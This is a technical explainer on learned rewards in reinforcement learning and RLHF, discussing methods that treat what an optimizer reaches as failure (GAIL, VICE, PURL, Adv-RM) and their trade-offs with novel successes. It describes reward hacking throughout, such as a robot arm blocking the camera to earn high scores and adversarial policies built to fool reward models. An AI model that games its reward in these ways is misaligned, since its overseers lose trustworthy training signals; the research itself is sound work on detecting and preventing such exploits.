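# Counting what an optimizer reaches as failure: the effect on learned rewards and on genuine improvements

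## How learned rewards are trained and where the presumption enters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward records how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward next time. The system being trained is called the policy when it is viewed as a rule for choosing actions or producing outputs. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For tasks such as shelving a book or answering a question helpfully, nobody can write down a formula for success, so developers train a second network to supply the reward. That network approximates human judgement and makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the network scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake.

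Several methods respond by presuming that everything the policy reaches while optimizing for reward is a failure, without anyone checking it. This removes many of the learned reward's mistakes, but it also counts some of the policy's real successes as failures.

### The training loop

The best-known learned rewards come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, break it into three steps. First, a starting policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on good answers, writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge marks the better one. Developers then use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer in place of the judge. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts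 the policy to raise that score.

The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. The formula stays the same however an answer came to be the rejected one, which matters later.

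During the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), from the score. π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to answer y for prompt x, and β sets the penalty's strength. The average of the log ratio over the current policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

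An optimizer-reached state is anything the policy produces while it is being trained to raise its reward, such as a camera image of a table or a paragraph of text.

### Why the score is reliable only near its training data

The reward model in this loop learned from the starting policy's answers. As Wolf and colleagues point out, optimization then moves the policy away from that starting point, and the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data.

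Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the average reward a policy earns from the reward model and the average it would earn from the true reward. The gap is at most C·√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. C equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and √L = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05 for a policy that has not moved (C = 1) and at most 0.5, half the scale, when C = 10. The bound does not apply if the policy produces outputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

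Actual error can fall below this ceiling, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. The paper checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the reward had no access to. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat as the policy changed, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. So drift makes errors possible, but their size depends on the reward.

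In the typical bad outcome, the training reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines, as Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The language model may learn to write long, confident answers that don't help, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the score.

An exploit is a state that scores well on the learned reward but isn't what people wanted, and reward hacking is seeking such states. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (PURL; Xu and Denil, 2019) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red cube on a blue one. The reward model took only camera images as input and had been trained on 200 recorded attempts labeled with their true rewards. The policy trained against it learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, and the reward model still gave a high score. In a second task, the arm dropped the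 object it was supposed to lift, but the score stayed high while the gripper was outside the picture.

More training data would help, but it is hard to know which data to collect. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, note that a fixed success classifier escapes exploitation only if its negative examples cover the entire state space, which is impossible even for a task like stacking cubes. But the policy keeps visiting states that the classifier overrates, so its own experience is an easy source of negative examples. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two common remedies for unreliable scores: retraining the reward model on fresh data during the run, or using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to familiar outputs. Either remedy can introduce the presumption that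 whatever the optimizer reaches is a failure.

### Three forms of the presumption

A presumed negative is an optimizer-reached state that a method labels or penalizes as bad without anyone having judged it.

**The policy's states become a classifier's negative class.** This form goes back to Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). Their method starts from reference examples, which can be demonstrations, goal images or human-written answers, as long as developers take them to be good. A discriminator, which is a classifier, learns to tell the reference examples from the policy's own behaviour. Write D(s) for the probability it gives to "reference" when it sees state s. (In GAIL proper, s is a state together with the action taken.) The discriminator minimizes the cross-entropy loss

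L(D) = −E_ref[log D(s)] − E_pol[log(1 − D(s))],

where E_ref is an average over reference examples and E_pol an average over the policy's states. A low score on a reference example raises the first term, and a high score on one of the policy's states raises the second. The policy's reward is

r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

With natural logarithms, a state with D = 0.1 earns a reward of about 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30. Each round of training then runs the policy, adds the states it reaches to the negative class, updates the discriminator, and updates the policy on the new reward.

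Papers differ on what D means. Ho and Ermon use it for the probability of "policy" and have the policy minimize the cost log D. Replacing their D with 1 − D gives the formulas above. From here on, D is the probability of "reference", as in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), which compares design choices across more than 500,000 trained agents. The reward formula also varies. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses log D, and other work uses D. All of these rewards rise with D, so a state that the discriminator learns to reject loses reward under any of them. However, Orsini and colleagues explain that −log(1 − D) is always positive and so favours long episodes, while log D is always negative and favours short ones.

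A GAIL label records where a state came from, and it is always correct about that. But when developers use D to measure success, labeling a state as the policy's amounts to labeling it a failure. VICE (variational inverse control with events), an earlier robotics method on which Singh and colleagues build, does this explicitly. Its reference examples show the finished task, its classifier estimates the probability of success, and every state the policy visits is used as a negative example.

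Researchers now use the same labelling for generative models. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies it to a model that plays chords along with a person. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply it to language models, labelling human text 1 and model text 0. Their reward is the discriminator's score, D, if the output passes an automatic check, such as a program's tests, and zero otherwise. They note that the discriminator need only train on outputs that pass, since D affects the reward only for those. Its negative class can then consist entirely of correct answers, which the method presumes are bad in manner.

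A reward model can be retrained on the policy's own outputs without presuming that those outputs are failures. In the iterated RLHF that Wolf and colleagues study, the current policy writes both answers in each new pair and a judge picks the better one. In their experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judges. The presumption enters when a method skips the judge and automatically labels the policy's output as the rejected answer in a pair.

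Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train a smaller "student" model on the text of a larger "teacher". For every prompt, the teacher's answer takes the place of y⁺ in the pairwise loss and the student's takes the place of y⁻, so the student's answer is always treated as the worse one, however good it is. This is plausible early in training and less so later. Their largest student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, finished with an average grade of 52.1 from GPT-4o on the main test set, against 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. If those grades track quality at all, a fair number of the student's late answers were at least as good as the teacher's answers to the same prompts.

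**One method penalizes outputs for being unusual.** Without relabeling anything, it subtracts more reward the farther an output lies from a trusted model's outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this distance inside the reward model's internal representation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the trusted model's outputs normally vary along it. The paper also flags an output as hacked if a distance that large would occur less than, say, 1% of the time among the trusted model's own outputs. A 1% threshold therefore also flags about one in a hundred of the trusted model's ordinary answers.

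Some evidence supports this form of penalty. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were consistently outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the trusted model's. But the penalty assumes the reverse, that outliers are hacked, and a good answer of a new kind could also be an outlier. The KL penalty is similar but milder. If the trained policy is 1,000 times likelier than the starting policy to give an answer, the penalty lowers the reward for that answer by about 6.9β, whether the answer is a trick or an improvement.

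A method that flags a sample as suspect can penalize it or screen it out. A penalty subtracts reward, which pushes the policy away from the sample. Screening leaves the sample out of the training update, so the policy learns nothing from it.

### The third slot

In one task, Singh and colleagues trained a real robot arm to insert a book into a shelf with more than one open slot. Instead of a written definition of success, they used eighty images of successful placements, covering both acceptable positions. The experiment did not include a third open slot that worked just as well but appeared in none of the images. If it had, and the robot put the book there during training, the presumption that whatever the robot reaches is a failure would be wrong.

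That placement is a novel success, meaning a genuine success of a kind missing from the reference examples. A discriminator receives the camera image as a negative example, a pairwise method ranks it below an image of the first slot, and a distance penalty lowers its reward because it looks unlike the other two.

Suppose instead that the robot holds the book up to the lens in a way that the classifier misclassifies as a filled shelf. This is an exploit, and the presumption correctly counts it as a failure. But the training procedure can't distinguish the two cases, because the policy reached both, no reference image shows either, and nobody has checked them.

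Two kinds of error are therefore possible. A false positive is a failure that the learned reward scores as a success, like the blocked camera. A false negative is a genuine success that a method labels, scores or penalizes as a failure, like the third slot. The presumption is meant to reduce false positives, even though it produces more false negatives.

The success share, written η, is the fraction of optimizer-reached states that are genuine successes. If training treats all of those states as negatives, η is also the fraction of those labels that are wrong. Suppose a beginner robot has a book properly shelved in 20 of 1,000 recorded states. Then η is 0.02 and the presumption of failure is right 98% of the time. Once the robot has the book properly shelved in 700 of 1,000 states, η is 0.7 and most of the labels are wrong. Xu and Denil note that η should rise as the policy improves. This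 is part of their case for positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and a mixed, unlabelled pool, with no known negatives.

How much harm the wrong labels do depends on the slot. When the robot uses one of the two slots in the reference images, those images raise D while the robot's nearly identical images lower it, and the score settles in between. No reference image raises D for the third slot, so its score depends on how far the classifier generalizes from the other two, and every book the robot puts there adds another negative label.

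## The case for counting what the optimizer reaches as failure

Mislabeling the third slot and leaving the blocked camera unlabeled both do harm. Early in a training run, tricks like the blocked camera are probably much more common than good placements that nobody photographed, and the case for the presumption starts from that difference.

### Why high scores collect mistakes

Suppose a robot's attempts can end in 10,000 states, 10 of which are successes. A classifier that recognizes all 10 and rejects 99% of the failures is almost always right about a state picked at random. But it also accepts the other 1% of the 9,990 failures, or about 100 states, so only 10 of the roughly 110 high-scoring states are successes. A policy that reached these high-scoring states equally often would succeed about 9% of the time. The actual rate may be lower because exploits are often easier to reach than successes.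 For example, swinging an arm in front of a camera takes less skill than stacking a cube.

The classifier is wrong about few states overall, but it is wrong about a large majority of the states that training favours. Singh and colleagues add that the errors the policy exploits are false positives, because training pushes it toward high scores.

The strength of this argument depends on how rare success is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 endings were genuine successes, the same classifier would give high scores to about 90 exploits and all 1,000 successes, so presuming that a high score meant failure would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

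In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues showed the effect in video games. They trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between 1.7-second clips, and it kept receiving new comparisons as the agent improved. They then froze the final reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose sharply.

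So a reward model can work well while it gets labels for the agent's recent behavior, and fail once the labels stop. In these experiments, though, an annotator, usually a program that read the true score, judged the new clips. The result supports collecting fresh labels on states the optimizer reaches, but it doesn't show that developers can assume what those labels would be.

Whether to assume failure depends on what each mistake costs. If nothing distinguishes the states in a pool, counting them all as failures is the cheaper choice when

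(1 − η) × (cost of rewarding an exploit) > η × (cost of suppressing a success).

For the beginner robot with η = 0.02, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the presumption is better unless suppressing a success is more than 49 times as harmful as rewarding an exploit. For the skilled robot with η = 0.7, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the presumption is better only if rewarding an exploit is more than 2.3 times as harmful as suppressing a success.

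There is some reason to think exploits do more harm than suppressed successes. Training repeatedly drives the policy back to an overrated state, until the policy may do little else. If a method suppresses one way of succeeding, the policy can usually still earn reward for others. This reasoning fails when the suppressed success is the only one the policy can reach, or when it is better than anything in the reference examples.

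Developers can also apply the rule to part of a pool. If a quick test picks out states that are nearly all exploits, η is low among those states even when it is high overall.

### The labels are free

In the book-shelving experiment, the robot passed through about 19,000 states in three hours. A person who spent ten seconds labelling each one would need more than 50 hours, whereas the presumption that they are all failures supplies the labels immediately.

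Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) offer VICE as one way to specify a reward in *SERL*, their software package for training real robots. They give two reasons for it. Developers don't have to collect negative examples, and the policy supplies the negatives the classifier needs, because they include any state that currently fools it.

The positive examples take effort to collect, and VICE can need many of them. Its first experiments used between 500 and 10,000 success states per task.

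### What an ideal discriminator learns

In the ideal case, labels that take no effort to collect can be useful even when many of them are wrong, because the wrong ones don't ruin the reward.

Take a single state s. Let p_ref(s) be how often it occurs among the reference examples and p_policy(s) how often it occurs among the policy's states. Its contribution to the discriminator's cross-entropy loss is

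−p_ref(s) log D(s) − p_policy(s) log(1 − D(s)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p_ref(s)/D(s) = p_policy(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore

D*(s) = p_ref(s) / (p_ref(s) + p_policy(s)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for image generators that learn by trying to fool a classifier. The proof assumes that the classifier can set its score separately at every state.

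Suppose that a share η of the policy's states are successes, and that these successes have the same distribution as the reference examples. At a successful state, p_policy(s) = η × p_ref(s), so D* = 1/(1 + η). At a failure, p_ref(s) = 0, so D* = 0. The reward −log(1 − D) is therefore log(1 + 1/η) for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Success share η | D for a success | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure |
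|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | no failures left |

In the middle row, half of the negative labels are wrong. This lowers the reward for success, but a success still gets a higher reward than a failure because the reference examples keep its score up, as they did for the two slots in the bookshelf images. The smaller gap matters in practice because noise in training can obscure it more easily.

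The calculation gives equal weight to the two classes. *MURAL* (2021), a related robotics method, enforces this by sampling as many success examples as policy states. If the policy's states outnumber the reference examples ten to one, D for a success falls to 1/(1 + 10η). At η = 0.5, D is 0.17 and the reward is 0.18, compared with 1.10 under equal weighting. The ranking still holds, but by a small margin.

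The method depends more on the assumption that the policy's successes are distributed like the reference examples. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out that VICE's score depends on how the user happened to choose the success examples, so maximizing it need not maximize the chance of success. Suppose 90% of the bookshelf images show the left slot and 10% the right, while the robot succeeds half the time and uses both slots equally. The formula gives D = 0.78 and a reward of 1.53 for the left slot, but D = 0.29 and a reward of 0.34 for the right, although the two placements are equally good. Both rewards are still higher than the reward for a failure. A novel success, which the table leaves out, has p_ref = 0 and gets the same reward as a failure.

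Developers would not want the ideal discriminator even if they could have it, because it gives every failure a reward of exactly 0. A book that stops a centimetre short of the slot earns no more than a book on the floor. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which trains VICE classifiers with the reward −log(1 − D), warns that the reward becomes sparse when the classifier separates the two classes too well. It smooths the classifier, partly by training it on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels (mixup), so that near misses earn partial reward. Real classifiers therefore approximate the table at best, and states that look alike influence each other's scores.

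*Self-Improving Robots* also gives an argument for this kind of classifier that is unrelated to exploits. The classifier compares states and ignores actions, so a robot can still earn full reward when it reaches a familiar result by a movement the demonstrator never made.

### VICE against a classifier trained once

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced VICE and compared it with an ordinary classifier trained once, before reinforcement learning began, to separate success states from states that a randomly acting policy had reached. VICE instead kept adding the current policy's states as negative examples.

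They used three simulated tasks. In Maze, the policy had to move a point through a small maze using an overhead image. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target using camera images and joint readings. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

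| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures come from a version in which the policy must be at the goal at every time step. A version in which it must get there at least once gave similar results, except that the fixed classifier did even worse on Ant. Its average of 3.93 means the robot tended to finish farther from the goal than it started. The gap is large on Ant and Pusher. On Maze it is small compared with the spread between runs, and five runs are too few to tell whether it is real.

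It is less clear how much of the gap the negative labels explain. VICE beat the true success signal on Ant and Pusher, and no method can do that just by removing false positives, since the true signal has none. Fu and colleagues attribute this result to shaping, meaning that the learned reward rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal. Shaping may also account for part of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier. The fixed classifier received no new negatives, and the experiment didn't include a classifier retrained on the policy's states with correct labels, which would have been harder to beat.

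Singh and colleagues later ran a version of VICE on a real robot arm, with ten test trials per task. With the fixed classifier, the arm failed every trial of all three tasks. With VICE, it draped a cloth over a box in every trial, shelved the book in 60% of trials, and never pushed the mug onto its coaster. Adding a few dozen human labels raised success to 100% on all three tasks. Counting the states the policy reached as failures clearly worked better than relying on old negative examples, but it did not always solve the task.

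VICE also has a partial answer to the shrinking reward in the earlier table. Its discriminator has the fixed form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where p is the learned part and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. As the policy gets better, π rises at the successful actions, and D can fall toward 0.5 without any fall in p. Singh and colleagues reward the robot with log p alone, so in principle success doesn't lose value as it becomes common. The correction is approximate. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, π measures how likely the policy is to take an action once it is in a state, and not how often it gets there, which leaves the negative examples biased.

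### Training an adversary to find the failures

Robots usually begin with η near zero, but a language model that already writes decent answers does not, so labelling its outputs as failures takes more justification. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide some justification in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, which describes Adv-RM, a method developed at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. They train a separate policy solely to produce bad answers that a reward model scores highly, and they count only that policy's answers as failures.

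The adversary works against two reward models. Call the target's score r₁ and the other model's score r₂, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt, a threshold T equals the average r₁ of the starting policy's answers. The adversary's reward is

- r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T,
- r₁ − C otherwise,

where C is a constant chosen so that missing the threshold is always worse. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With weights like these, the adversary does best when it just keeps the target satisfied and makes the other model's score as low as it can.

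A filter then keeps an answer only if r₁ exceeds T and r₁ − λr₂ has a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's answers. If the values of r₁ − λr₂ follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of the starting policy's answers would pass this second test.

Each surviving answer becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair without anyone reading it. The preferred answer comes from the starting policy and must have an above-average r₁, so that a poor answer isn't labeled as good. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model too. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

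When Bukharin and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. They put the overall gain at three times as many steps before reward hacking. The best quality reached improved only slightly in their simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the main benefit is that developers can stop training late with less risk of reward hacking. Performance fell when they used more than about 1,000 pairs, perhaps because the adversary's answers are too similar. The labels were free, but the adversary required extra computation. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

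#### When disagreement is a sign of a bad answer

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts true quality. The correlation was −0.05 among the starting policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with disagreement accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in quality among ordinary answers and 49% among adversarial ones.

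A method that subtracts reward for disagreement throughout training would therefore mostly add noise, because it would penalize good and bad ordinary answers almost equally. Extreme disagreement is much better evidence, and the filter keeps only the extremes. However, the −0.70 comes from answers that a policy had learned to make bad, so it doesn't establish that an honest answer with the same disagreement would be just as poor.

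The method also misses errors that the two reward models share. If both overrate an answer, r₂ is high, so the adversary gets little reward for it and the exploit never enters the training data.

#### How many of the automatic labels are wrong?

Bukharin and colleagues asked judges to compare the adversary's answers with ordinary ones, which makes a rough estimate possible. The researchers attacked three large reward models and counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the adversary's answer while the judge preferred the ordinary one. The judges were four people, who rated 50 pairs per method, and two language models. For comparison, the researchers tested a policy trained on the reward model in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks.

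| Reward model | Adversary, human judges | Adversary, DeepSeek-R1 | Adversary, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Human judges found that between 0% and 21% of the adversary's answers, about 13% on average, were not worse than the ordinary ones. This probably overestimates how often the automatic label is wrong, because the judges could call a tie, and because an attack also counted as failed if the reward model wasn't fooled, in which case the filter should have removed the answer. However, the figure comes from a related experiment, not from the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues went on to retrain. In the simulated setting, where they did retrain the models they had attacked, the stand-in for human judgement rated more than 99%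 of the adversary's answers as worse.

The exploits may explain some of the variation. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, which are clearly bad. The 340-billion-parameter model overrated answers without punctuation, but such answers can still be correct. Llama 405B's 24% stands out, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may fool language-model judges too.

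Even at η = 0.21, the decision rule favours presuming failure unless suppressing a good answer does nearly four times as much harm as rewarding an exploit. The automatic label therefore looks sound for Adv-RM.

The last column gives much less support to the presumption in general. Developers had deliberately overtrained this policy on a flawed reward, yet people judged its answers worse only about a fifth of the time. Bukharin and colleagues describe many of its answers as high-quality with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. If a method had labelled all the policy's answers "rejected", roughly four labels in five would have been wrong or at best arguable. The presumption would then be worthwhile only if an exploit did about four times as much harm as a suppressed success. So optimizing against a reward model does not by itself make most answers failures. The adversary's answers were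 reliably bad because its objective rewarded it for finding answers that a second reward model disliked.

The ablations in the simulated setting support the same conclusion. Under a stricter test, which required the adversary's answer to be far below the usual quality, the full method succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts. Success fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, so the choice of objective mattered more than the filter.

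Later work has continued to use adversaries. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models. Policies trained on the resulting rewards drifted less from the starting policy, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) paired a "Hacker" policy with an "Auditor" that learned to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that exploits share features a detector can learn. If so, developers may eventually be able to apply the presumption of failure to a much narrower set of outputs.

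### Ranking demonstrations above the agent

Ibarz and colleagues tried a milder version of the presumption years earlier. In some of their Atari runs, they paired each of the agent's first clips with a random clip from a human demonstration and automatically labeled the demonstration as better. On the full schedule, this added 1,000 pairs to the 6,800 that an annotator judged. The agent's clips in these added pairs all came from before reinforcement learning began, when it had only learned to imitate the demonstrations. After that, the annotator supplied every label.

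The automatic pairs improved performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, made no significant difference in most of the other games, and reduced performance in Breakout. This pattern follows the quality of the demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrator averaged about 33,000 points and the agent trained with automatic pairs finished with about 3,000, so ranking the demonstrator first would rarely have misled the reward model about who played better. In Breakout, the demonstrator averaged 38 points and never used the best strategy, tunneling through the bricks to bounce the ball behind the wall. The agent finished with about 85 points even though the automatic pairs lowered its score.

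Some of the labels that helped were probably false as statements about the score. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none. A demonstration clip of a character walking down a corridor scores no higher than an agent clip of it standing still. Ranking the demonstration first still gives the reward model information about where the demonstrator was heading, which may be more useful than an accurate tie in games where random exploration finds nothing.

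## The case for treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Ibarz and colleagues took their automatic labels only from clips recorded before reinforcement learning began. GAIL and VICE keep adding such labels throughout a run, even after the policy has learned to succeed. Xu and Denil argue that this suits imitation, which is seldom what developers want. Someone who supplies pictures of a shelved book wants the book on the shelf, and doesn't care whether a classifier could tell the robot's result from the pictures. On this view the reference examples are examples of success, so the opposite class should contain failures. The policy's states include both successes and failures, and the share of successes, η, rises as the policy improves. Nobody has sorted them, so Xu and Denil treat them as unlabelled.

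*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes what can go wrong when the policy's states are all labelled as failures. At the start of training the policy always fails, so any successful episode must be a demonstration, and the discriminator can separate the two classes by success alone. Once the policy succeeds regularly, this no longer works. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by using incidental features of the demonstrations, and the policy's successes may end up with rewards as low as its failures. The ideal discriminator described earlier would stop at D = 0.5 because it can't separate identical states, but a real network trains on a finite set of demonstrations and can memorize them.

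### Dropping the highest-scoring states

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a policy that follows instructions. The paper's method, AGILE, trains the policy in a simulated five-by-five grid, where it moves coloured blocks to satisfy commands such as placing a red circle directly above a blue square. Each reference example pairs an instruction with a finished grid, and each negative example pairs an instruction with a state the policy recently reached. The reward is 1 if D is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

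That cut-off can remove the reward for successes when the policy is good, because the ideal discriminator's score for a success falls as η rises. At η = 0.9 the score is 0.53, so a small error can reduce the reward to zero. At η = 1 the score is exactly 0.5, and the reward is always zero. Lopsided reference examples make this worse. In the earlier bookshelf calculation, the right-hand slot still got a small reward, but under AGILE's rule it would get none.

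Bahdanau and colleagues' remedy is to rank the policy's recent states by D, discard the highest-scoring ones as possible successes, and use only the rest as negatives. They call the fraction they keep the anticipated negative rate. At a rate of 25%, getting 128 negatives for a batch requires drawing 512 states and discarding the 384 that score highest.

With that setting, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, averaged over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward, with an extra prediction task to help it learn, reached 99.9%. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept more of the states as negatives, the policy improved faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern, which fits their explanation that wrong labels do little harm early in training and a lot later. But it was false positives that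 increased, while false negatives stayed below 3%, so the wrong labels did not simply teach the reward model to reject successes.

A rate as low as 25% makes sense given how episodes work in this grid. Each lasts 30 steps, and the policy earns reward for every step it spends in a goal state. A skilled policy that reaches a goal state in seven or eight steps and stays there spends about three quarters of the episode being rewarded. The best rate therefore probably depends as much on episode length as on task difficulty, and Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for each task.

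A rule that keeps the highest-scoring states out of the negatives also keeps out exploits, because they score highly too. Bahdanau and colleagues give a related warning that keeping too few states may leave out the negatives from which the reward model would learn most. Discarding a fixed fraction is a partial safeguard. If the policy spends nearly all its time in one exploit, some of those states must fall into the quarter still used as negatives, and the discriminator learns to reject them. But an exploit that fills half the pool and outscores everything else never becomes a negative example. The 99.5% is also weak evidence of how the rule would do on a robot, because a small grid of blocks, with no camera to obstruct, offers few exploits.

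The method did cope with successes that the examples didn't show. In a second task, the policy had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a square. There were about 390 million correct layouts, and the reward model trained on 100,000 of them. People who checked 200 final grids judged 58% correct. The rate was 92% when only the four needed blocks were present and 24% when four blocks of another colour were also present. The new layouts were instances of familiar shapes, though, which is a much easier test than a new kind of success.

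### Estimating the loss on failures without finding them

Positive-unlabelled learning, which Xu and Denil's PURL applies to rewards, estimates the loss on the policy's failure states without requiring labels that separate them from successes.

The derivation uses four averages of the discriminator's loss:

- A_pos is the average of −log D(s) over the reference examples, which is their loss under the correct label.
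- R_pos is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over the reference examples, which is what their loss would be if someone labelled them failures.
- R_unlabelled is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over all the policy's states.
- R_neg is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over the policy's failures alone.

With correct labels, the discriminator would minimize η·A_pos + (1 − η)·R_neg. Nobody can compute R_neg directly, because nobody knows which states are failures. But the policy's states consist of a share η of successes and a share 1 − η of failures, so R_unlabelled is a weighted average over the two groups. If the policy's successes are distributed like the reference examples, R_pos can stand in for the average over the successes:

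R_unlabelled = η·R_pos + (1 − η)·R_neg.

Rearranging gives the identity on which the method rests:

(1 − η)·R_neg = R_unlabelled − η·R_pos.

Substituting this into the loss with correct labels gives the PU loss, which contains nothing that needs sorting:

L_PU = η·A_pos + R_unlabelled − η·R_pos.

Suppose the discriminator can't tell the policy's successes from the reference examples, so it gives both the same score x. Under the ordinary loss, the reference examples pull x up, the policy's successes pull it down, and x settles at 0.67 when η = 0.5. In the PU loss, the subtracted term exactly cancels the downward pull, leaving only −η·log x, so x rises toward 1.

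The formula has a weakness. R_unlabelled − η·R_pos is supposed to equal (1 − η)·R_neg, which can't be negative. A large network can nevertheless drive it far below zero by memorizing the reference examples, because R_pos grows without limit as their scores approach 1. Xu and Denil therefore use a correction that Kiryo and colleagues introduced in 2017:

L = η·A_pos + max(−β, R_unlabelled − η·R_pos),

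where β is a small allowance for noise, often zero. Below that floor, lowering the difference no longer lowers the loss. In Xu and Denil's algorithm, a difference below the floor also triggers an update in the opposite direction, which raises the scores of the policy's states and lowers those of the reference examples.

### A batch of six states

Suppose a batch contains two reference images of shelved books and four of the policy's states, two showing well-shelved books and two showing failures. The developers have correctly set η = 0.5, and β is 0. Three discriminators all give the reference images 0.9. On the policy's states, one is accurate, one rejects all four, and one accepts the failures and rejects the successes.

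For the accurate one, A_pos is −log 0.9 = 0.105 and R_pos is −log 0.1 = 2.303. The policy's two successes each have a loss of 2.303 and its two failures each have a loss of 0.105, so the average, R_unlabelled, is 1.204. Subtracting 0.5 × 2.303 leaves 0.053, which is half the average loss on the two failures, as expected from the identity. Adding 0.5 × 0.105 gives a PU loss of 0.11.

| Discriminator | D for policy's successes | D for policy's failures | Ordinary loss | PU loss, uncorrected | PU loss, corrected |
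|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rejects everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.99 | 0.05 |
| Wrong way round | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

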